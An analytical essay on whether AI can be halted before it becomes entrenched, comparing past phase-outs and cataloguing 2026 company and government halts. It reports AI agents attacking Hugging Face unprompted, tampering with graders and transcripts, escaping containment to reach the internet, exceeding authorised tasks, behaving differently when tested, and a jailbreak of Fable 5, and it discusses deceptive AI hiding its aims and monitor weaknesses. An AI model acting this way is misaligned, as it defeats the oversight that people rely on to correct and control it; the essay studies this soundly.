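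Supersonic airliners mostly disappeared early. Around 1970 scientists worried that fleets of them would damage the ozone layer, and many more people objected to the noise. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's version in 1971, before it had flown. Critics also objected to the project's cost, so it is hard to say how much the environmental warnings mattered. Histories of dangerous technologies rarely mention the plane, because it was stopped before it could become dangerous.

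Hindsight also distorts the dates of first warnings. A historian who knows that asbestos kills can search the archives for the first person who said so and find Lucy Deane, but her 1898 report was one of many about dusty trades, and some other warnings of that period presumably proved wrong. The European Environment Agency itself acknowledges that too much precaution can deprive society of useful innovations and lines of research.

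These biases favour different sides. Forgotten successes make early halts look rarer than they were. But famous successes such as the Montreal Protocol may make late halts look easier than they were, because a dangerous technology that people never stopped can seem like an ordinary part of life. Cars, for example, still kill more than a million people a year, but few people count them as a technology that people failed to stop.

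Military competition is also rare in these histories. Banning asbestos in buildings, for example, raised no fear of losing a war to a rival that kept using it. Leaded petrol is the closest to an exception. During the Second World War it improved the performance of aircraft and tanks, and a German memo found afterwards described modern warfare as impossible without it. A government that tried to ban it in 1942 would have faced opposition from its own air force. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel, decades after cars stopped using it.

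Most of the phase-outs were also very slow. Ninety-nine years passed between Deane's report in 1898 and the French asbestos ban in 1997, and about 60 between the 1925 conference and the end of leaded petrol in American cars. Even the Montreal Protocol, remembered as a quick response, came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Evidence against asbestos could build up for a century because the mineral stayed the same, whereas evidence about an AI model may concern a system that its developer replaced months ago. The 737 MAX shows that governments can act within days, but only when they can count a product's failures.

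### Substitutes and narrow halts

The selection problems make it unsafe to say how often visible harm leads to a halt, but they matter less for describing the halts that occurred. In every lasting halt among these cases, people had a tolerable substitute or gave up only part of the technology. Drivers got unleaded petrol, builders got mineral wool, and airlines flew other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. Germans and Italians got their electricity from other sources, and Australian adults kept social media.

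Dependence on a technology usually delayed a halt, sometimes with terrible consequences. But dependence fell when a substitute improved or the interests of a powerful company changed, as those of General Motors and DuPont did. There was then much less resistance to a halt when harm became visible. Visible harm alone often led to less than campaigners wanted, such as dust rules that nobody enforced or a suspension of sales that ended within about a year.

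By this standard, none of these earlier technologies offers a precedent for permanently halting all use of frontier AI once most people rely on it. A halt to training has better precedents, because people would keep the models they already have, as the Swiss kept their reactors when they stopped building new ones. But the Swiss didn't have to worry that another country's new reactors would give that country power over them.

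## Will evidence of danger arrive before AI is too entrenched to stop?

Governments stopped the use of leaded petrol and asbestos decades after the first warnings. Convincing evidence that AI is dangerous might also come late, and by then a halt could be more disruptive than anyone is willing to accept. A small model shows why it matters whether that evidence arrives before society depends heavily on AI. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

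### A model with invented numbers

Let C be the cost of halting AI and W the will to halt it, in the same units. After t years:

- C = 10 + 5t
- W = 4 + 3t

A halt is feasible when W is greater than C. W starts 6 below C and the gap widens by 2 each year, so W never exceeds C without intervention.

Now suppose that an AI disaster adds 15 to W at once, and that this extra alarm halves every six months.

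| Year of the disaster | Cost of a halt | Will just before | Will just after | How long a halt is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 19 | About six months |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 25 | About three months |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 31 | About two weeks |
| 5 | 35 | 19 | 34 | Not at all |

The later the same disaster happens, the less time a halt is feasible, and after four and a half years the disaster cannot make one feasible even for a day. Even an earlier disaster makes a halt feasible only for a short time. The disaster in year 2 would have to add about 33 to W, instead of 15, to keep a halt feasible for nine months.

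Two disasters close together could make a halt feasible when neither would be enough alone. If one happened in year 5 and another six months later, half of the first one's effect would remain when the second struck, and a halt would be feasible for about two months.

If W grows by 6 a year instead of 3, it overtakes C after year 6 without any disaster, and waiting makes a halt easier. The dispute about a late halt is therefore about whether W or the cost, C, rises faster and, if C does, whether a large enough shock will come early.

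### What is known about the two growth rates

Revenue is a rough guide to the cost of halting the use of AI, and it has grown much faster than C does in the model. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. That rate cannot last long, because it would take a company with Anthropic's $81 billion of annual revenue to $5 trillion in two years, about a sixth of the US economy.

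Dependence inside the laboratories is growing quickly too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey of what the company's researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

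Nobody has measured W, but the Pew surveys suggest that the model's assumption that alarm fades within months may be wrong. Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and was almost as high two years later. But the salience of AI may have faded much faster, as Downs would expect.

### The case for early evidence

AI companies look for some dangerous abilities before they release a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had ten working days to test it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research. Real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have also come before any catastrophe.

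In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes how such evidence changed the debate. He writes that for years, people who expected AI to transform the world could not convince policymakers, because the AI of the day looked about as important as a new consumer app. The evidence of its power and risks became "undeniable" only in the few months before the essay, he says, and he gives Mythos Preview as the best example.

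On this account, the evidence came before a catastrophe but later than needed. Amodei worries that early policy measures are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He thinks another year or two of the current trend would probably produce what he calls powerful AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, while Congress can take several years to act. A law Congress began drafting in June 2026 could therefore arrive after the systems it was meant to govern.

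Amodei also defends having waited. Legislators who write rules early may target the wrong risks, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. He says rigid safety requirements in Anthropic's own voluntary policy could easily lead to 95 per cent of compliance work going on things that hardly matter, while leaving out some of the largest risks. Such mistakes would be harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

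That is a real drawback of acting early, but the same reasoning could justify waiting every time. Amodei says AI may soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material and need harsher rules, yet he advises against getting ahead of the evidence. If proof of the greater danger also arrives a year late, governments will have less time to recover, because AI will be more powerful by then. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more worried and wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

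"Undeniable" was also too strong, since Trump called the warnings a hoax in September. But Mythos Preview did change some minds in Washington. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan eventually joined him and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. The evidence moved her towards regulation, which is far from a halt. Even Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous releases went well beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

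### Warnings that people misread

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that clear evidence will come in time. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book from August 2025, they point out that AI models had already lied to testers and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, yet the public hardly reacted. There was always an excuse to dismiss the results, such as that the behaviour was rare or the experiment contrived, and a slightly more competent attempt the next year would no longer seem new.

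They do not expect danger to grow in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. People would be unable to respond to a superintelligent AI that turned against them, so any disaster they survive and learn from will probably involve a much weaker system. People may also learn the wrong lesson from that disaster, for example that the world needs better AI to defend itself.

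Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would know how to learn from a failure. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

People can even disagree about whether a warning has occurred. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If a company caught a model copying its own weights to another computer, a specialist might be horrified because she knows what a more capable model could do next. A national security official might see only a fault that the company found and fixed.

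Some of this pessimism now looks too strong. The incidents of 2026 did alarm people, and the heads of the companies responsible asked for regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is also less bleak than it first appears. They say the world failed to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory. But they add in a note that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research. That was still five years after the pandemic began, which would be a long delay for AI.

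### Systems that hide their aims

The most worrying argument for late evidence concerns deception. To take power from people, an AI with harmful aims would need at least three abilities: to defeat them, to hide its intentions, and to judge whether an attempt would succeed. If it became good at hiding and judging before it was able to win, it would behave well until it could win, and the first attempt anyone saw would succeed. Testing might not reveal the danger, because the AI would also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

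Evidence gathered before such an attempt would be worse than no evidence, because it would suggest that the AI was safe. This is a problem for Amodei's position that companies can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as Common Dreams reports. A deceptive system might never give him a reason to change his mind.

The usual reply is that lesser failures will come first. One contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, an online discussion, thinks developers will probably encounter other kinds of failure and gradually remove them, until the only failures left are those of patient, treacherous AIs. Whether the early failures serve as warnings depends on how far people generalise from them. Another contributor suggests that the range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail at a takeover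 is narrow. Someone replies by asking whether that is true of humans. It clearly isn't, since many criminals can do terrible harm but could never seize a country.

The way companies develop AI also makes early attempts to take power more likely. A model that wanted power might try despite poor odds, because its developer could replace or retrain it within months, before its odds improved. Different companies also train many different models, and some would presumably misjudge their chances.

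The Hugging Face attack supports the reply, because at least in this case, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done before they were good at it. They tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, but investigators still worked out what had happened.

But lesser failures may not stay visible. If developers train away each failure they can see, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones they cannot see. Two quiet years after a burst of alarming incidents could mean that AI had become safer, or that it had become better at hiding its failures. Voters and politicians would probably assume it was safer and lose interest. People who want to cite these failures to argue for a halt may therefore have to do so while the failures are still visible.

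### AI that does AI research

Evidence could also come too late because AI progress itself speeds up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an article published in September. The group of more than 20 researchers includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research.

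Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new discoveries then grows faster than the AI workforce. An analysis the article cites puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

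Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and list several things that could slow the loop. Experiments need computing power, useful data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. But if the loop did start, it would outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance.

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that its benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It also warned that the benchmarks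 cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by saying the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, some of the best evidence of acceleration will remain secret because it is dangerous to publish.

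The evidence also lags behind events. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published that opinion on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At roughly double speed, AI advanced as much in those 16 weeks as it would have in about 32 weeks at the old pace.

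*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that there is no common measure of how far AI research has been automated, and that it is unclear what data would be needed to measure the loop. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the acceleration surprised METR's own team. The clearest signs came from models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress was steady.

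### Losing the will to stop and losing the ability

A halt can come too late in two ways. AI may become locked in, so that people could still switch it off but will not accept the losses. Or developers may lose technical control, so that AI systems keep running regardless of what people decide. Evidence of danger could arrive before one of these happens but after the other.

| When convincing evidence arrives | What a government would face |
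|---|---|
| Before lock-in and before loss of control | A halt would work, and people could afford it |
| After lock-in, before loss of control | A halt would work, but it would cost more than most people would accept |
| After loss of control, before lock-in | People would accept the cost, but the system would not obey |
| After both | People could not afford a halt, and it might not work |

Leaded petrol and asbestos could become entrenched, but they could not resist removal. Many people died because the evidence came late, yet bans still protected later generations. A government facing an entrenched AI would be in a similar position, and could compensate those who lose out, wait for a substitute or phase out the technology slowly.

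None of those remedies would help against an AI that had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach. Halting the training of new models might prevent more such systems but would not remove the escaped one. Loss of control can also be partial or temporary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside the environment meant to contain them, and the company later contained them again.

Rapid progress in AI research makes it more likely that loss of control would come before lock-in. Laboratories can use a better model in their own research almost immediately, whereas hospitals and banks take years to reorganise around a new technology. AI could therefore become uncontrollable while most of the economy could still manage without it. If progress were slow, lock-in would probably come first.

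Chan and colleagues describe another danger that falls between the two. An AI might obey its owner perfectly while making that owner too powerful for courts, legislatures or other states to restrain. The owner would still control the AI, but other people who wanted to halt it could not.

Job losses and cyberattacks can build up as people use AI more, so they may well persuade the public that AI is dangerous before anyone loses control of it. But they are evidence of harms other than loss of control, and a government could address those harms without halting AI. Conclusive proof that people cannot regain control of an AI might come only after one has escaped for good.

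### The pace of AI and the pace of law

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated that work with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

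Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from ordinary work are less impressive too. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap between the forecasts and actual ability is widening. His measure is the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which grew slowly between June and October.

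The same company's data show faster growth at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI found that agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task that agents could complete at least 23 per cent of the time doubled in seven months or less. So AI may be much less capable in real work than METR's chart suggests and still be improving quickly compared with how fast governments act.

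The table below shows how much longer those tasks would become during some earlier responses to technology, if the trend continued.

| Response | Time taken | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| The Pentagon's removal of Claude | 220 days | 4 times | 2 times |
| Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill | 17 months | 26 times | 5 times |
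| California's SB 53 after the launch of ChatGPT | 34 months | About 700 times | 29 times |
| The pandemic agreement | Over 3 years | Over 1,000 times | Over 35 times |

The largest numbers are too uncertain to take literally. A thousandfold increase would mean AI could do tasks that take one person about 20 years, and few people would expect the trend to hold that long without interruption. AI that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slower rate, a law that took as long as SB 53 would apply to systems very different from the ones its drafters had studied.

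The two fastest responses were also the least similar to halting frontier AI. PauseAI's treaty would have to cover far more than the Chernobyl conventions did, and states that are competing with each other would have to agree to it.

Some politicians have asked companies to move first. In a letter of 4 September 2026, they called on frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a shared limit on their pace, with independent checks (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said this should not replace action by governments. A company can act sooner than a legislature, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining, but that delay was six weeks, less than half of METR's latest doubling time.

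## What started and ended the halts of AI work so far?

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause but did not lead to one. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But governments could have used the time to work on inspections and treaties, which take years to prepare and can be developed without a dangerous model to study.

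Italy imposed a much narrower halt days after the letter. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority was worried about privacy, and objected to a leak of users' data, the lack of age checks, and training on personal data without a clear legal basis. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after meeting the authority's demands by adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

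The other halts in the table all took place in 2026.

| Who ordered the halt | What stopped | Why | How long it lasted | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, 2023 | Use of ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy | Four weeks, until OpenAI changed its practices | ChatGPT elsewhere, and all training |
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos models | Their skill at hacking | About four months, until a version with more safeguards was ready | Access for selected partners, and training |
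| US Commerce Department, June | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | 18 days, until Anthropic added safeguards and made promises | Older models, and training |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking skill | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and external hacking tests | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks | Other training, and sales |
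| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet without permission | 11 days, until OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it found | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Open-ended when announced | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks, due to end in January | Current models and smaller research runs |

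### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. It was in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public, but it had safeguards for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it.

Some officials already doubted that such models should go straight to the public. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean writes that even David Sacks, who later dismissed the companies' calls for regulation, seemed to accept that a model like Mythos Preview needed a staggered release.

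Then researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack. Their finding led to the government's order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers the same day, without trying to sort them by nationality.

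Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that the government had not explained its position in detail in writing. It also said other capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability. If so, the order removed little danger, because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

Anthropic and the government negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose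 the controls.

The government ended the halt because it had found terms it could accept, though officials were still afraid. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

### Who pressed for and against the order

Customers had limited reason to fight the order, since most had used Fable 5 for no more than three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. But Greenberg Traurig warned that companies whose software automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model might lose service, even if all their staff were American.

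Many of the complaints came after the model returned. Users found that the safeguards, which had persuaded the government to end the halt, made the model refuse basic biology questions and handle fewer coding tasks. They also disliked a plan to limit how much subscribers could use it. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests and extended subscribers' full access until 12 July.

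Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so investors could not protest by selling them on the stock market. Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had the clearest role of any investor. Amazon's researchers supplied the evidence for the order, though that does not mean the company wanted the models switched off.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers criticised Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A halt by one state can therefore give its allies a reason to build their own frontier models, which would make a later halt harder to organise.

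At the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first and released it more widely in July. Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### What the June order proves

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first time a government's intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model. Italy had prompted a suspension three years earlier, but only within Italy, while the June order stopped access everywhere within a day. The order shows that a government can stop a frontier model after it has gone on sale.

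The order is weaker evidence about a late halt because Fable 5 was so new that almost nobody depended on it. Since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, the same order in December would have cost the company and its customers much more. The government also didn't restrict training, so Anthropic could keep working on better models while it negotiated.

The order's worldwide effect was also partly accidental. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so a company that could check each user's nationality might have kept selling to Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to prepare such checks. If AI companies do, the next order of this kind may cut off fewer users.

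Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that American interventions in access to AI are often partly reversed but usually leave something behind. In this case, the government still had Anthropic's promises about future models and Lutnick's threat to bring the controls back. A second order would probably be quicker to negotiate, and perhaps easier to justify.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. They also tried to tamper with the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

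In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) attributes that hold to the discovery that Astra, a new model, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests.

The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, the model knew about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the largest run.

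80,000 Hours blames competition, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Competition explains why company halts tend to be short, but it doesn't prove that fear of rivals decided the timing of Astra's release, because OpenAI may have judged its precautions good enough.

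Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out of its research systems, then repaired the several previously unknown flaws they found and tightened its network restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

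OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, so for three weeks people who had read about the pause could have believed it was still in effect. The company had decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

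In late September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. This halt to a release was fairly cheap because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A company also has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### Anthropic's delay

After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests, the company halted external hacking tests and paused some training environments for several weeks. These environments are sets of practice tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. Anthropic paused only the riskier ones, so its other training could continue.

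The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei presented the decision as proactive. This is some evidence that halts can happen without an accident, though the summer's accidents presumably affected his thinking.

According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This work should make the models harder to steal. It may also help with a later halt, since a thief could keep training a stolen model after its developer had stopped.

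Amodei says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. The six-week delay is at most about a quarter of that gap, so it would not by itself let China catch up.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI, but it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he describes the company's measures as experiments and has not made them permanent commitments.

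The pretraining delay had not ended by early December, and Anthropic may extend it beyond January.

### Calls for a slower pace

A company that stops alone risks falling behind its competitors, so many people in the industry want a slowdown that covers everyone. More than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI (The AI Daily Brief, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Days earlier, most large technology companies had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed that letter too, after a brief delay, but Anthropic did not. Supporting both positions is awkward because open models would keep improving while the leading companies slowed down.

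Amodei took up the employees' phrase for his September essay. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in some banks.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some such agreements would need government support for legal reasons.
- The United States and its allies would seek an arrangement with China and other authoritarian states.

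An Anthropic co-founder said that pacing AI development does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should begin voluntarily, since laws take time.

Amodei's proposal did not persuade the governments it depended on. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese reaction is not surprising, since Amodei combined his offer of talks with a call for tighter controls on chips.

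Amodei's November essay also outlined a law that would go further than a ban on dangerous releases. Regulators could block the training or internal use of a model if its abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A government agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei did not suggest any values. Depending on how strict the agency was, the law could bring training to a real halt or never be used.

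Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China stopped too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, an agreement with China would not be enough to change his position.

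On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Regulators or companies could raise the limit as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

They favour measuring intelligence with "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on this score. A limit based on a single number would be easier to check than a general promise of caution, but a model could predict text well without being dangerous, or become more dangerous through better tools while its score stayed the same.

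Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Like Amodei, they support a halt only if certain conditions arise, so it matters a great deal who decides whether those conditions have arisen.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They met officials again on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports as follows:

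| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a fairly direct response to the incidents of July and September. But these milestones do not require a company to stop training if its controls fail, and the companies hire their own auditors.

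The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that the accord is not binding and that no public authority in the United States has the legal power to halt dangerous AI. The June order shows that the claim about legal power is slightly overstated, though it is closer to the truth for training, which the order did not cover.

The accord might still help with verification. If an external auditor had been working at OpenAI in October, the public might have learned sooner that training had resumed. That would require the auditor to publish its findings, or at least to report them to the government.

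### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think these pauses and essays are marketing. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, argues this about Anthropic's latest delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin, so they have only Anthropic's word for both. The share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so Amodei's announcement 11 days after the listing was not new. New versions of Fable and Mythos still came out on schedule on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement.

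Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, before the listing, as a risk that could cost it revenue. A company that only wanted to raise its share price would probably not have presented a delay that way, and TechTrenches accepts that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

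Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He has said, for example, that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That is the company's own estimate, but a four-month delay in such a close race must have set it back somewhat.

Amodei's outline covers only frontier companies, so a start-up would be exempt until it reached the frontier. That makes it harder to suspect that the rules are meant to hold back newer competitors. OpenAI openly says that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from being at a competitive disadvantage. This argument serves its own interests, but any company that wanted to slow down safely would need the same protection.

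Zvi, by contrast, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its interests, but thinks its measures are far too weak. He also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Better access would also help answer TechTrenches, because an evaluator inside the company could confirm whether a training run had started.

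### Cheap halts

None of the halts in the table took away a frontier model that many people had come to rely on. Italians had used ChatGPT for four months when it was blocked, and other customers had used Fable 5 for three days. The other halts affected training or unreleased models, so customers kept the models they had. We would expect this pattern if the dependence argument is right that reliance on AI allows only halts that cause little disruption.

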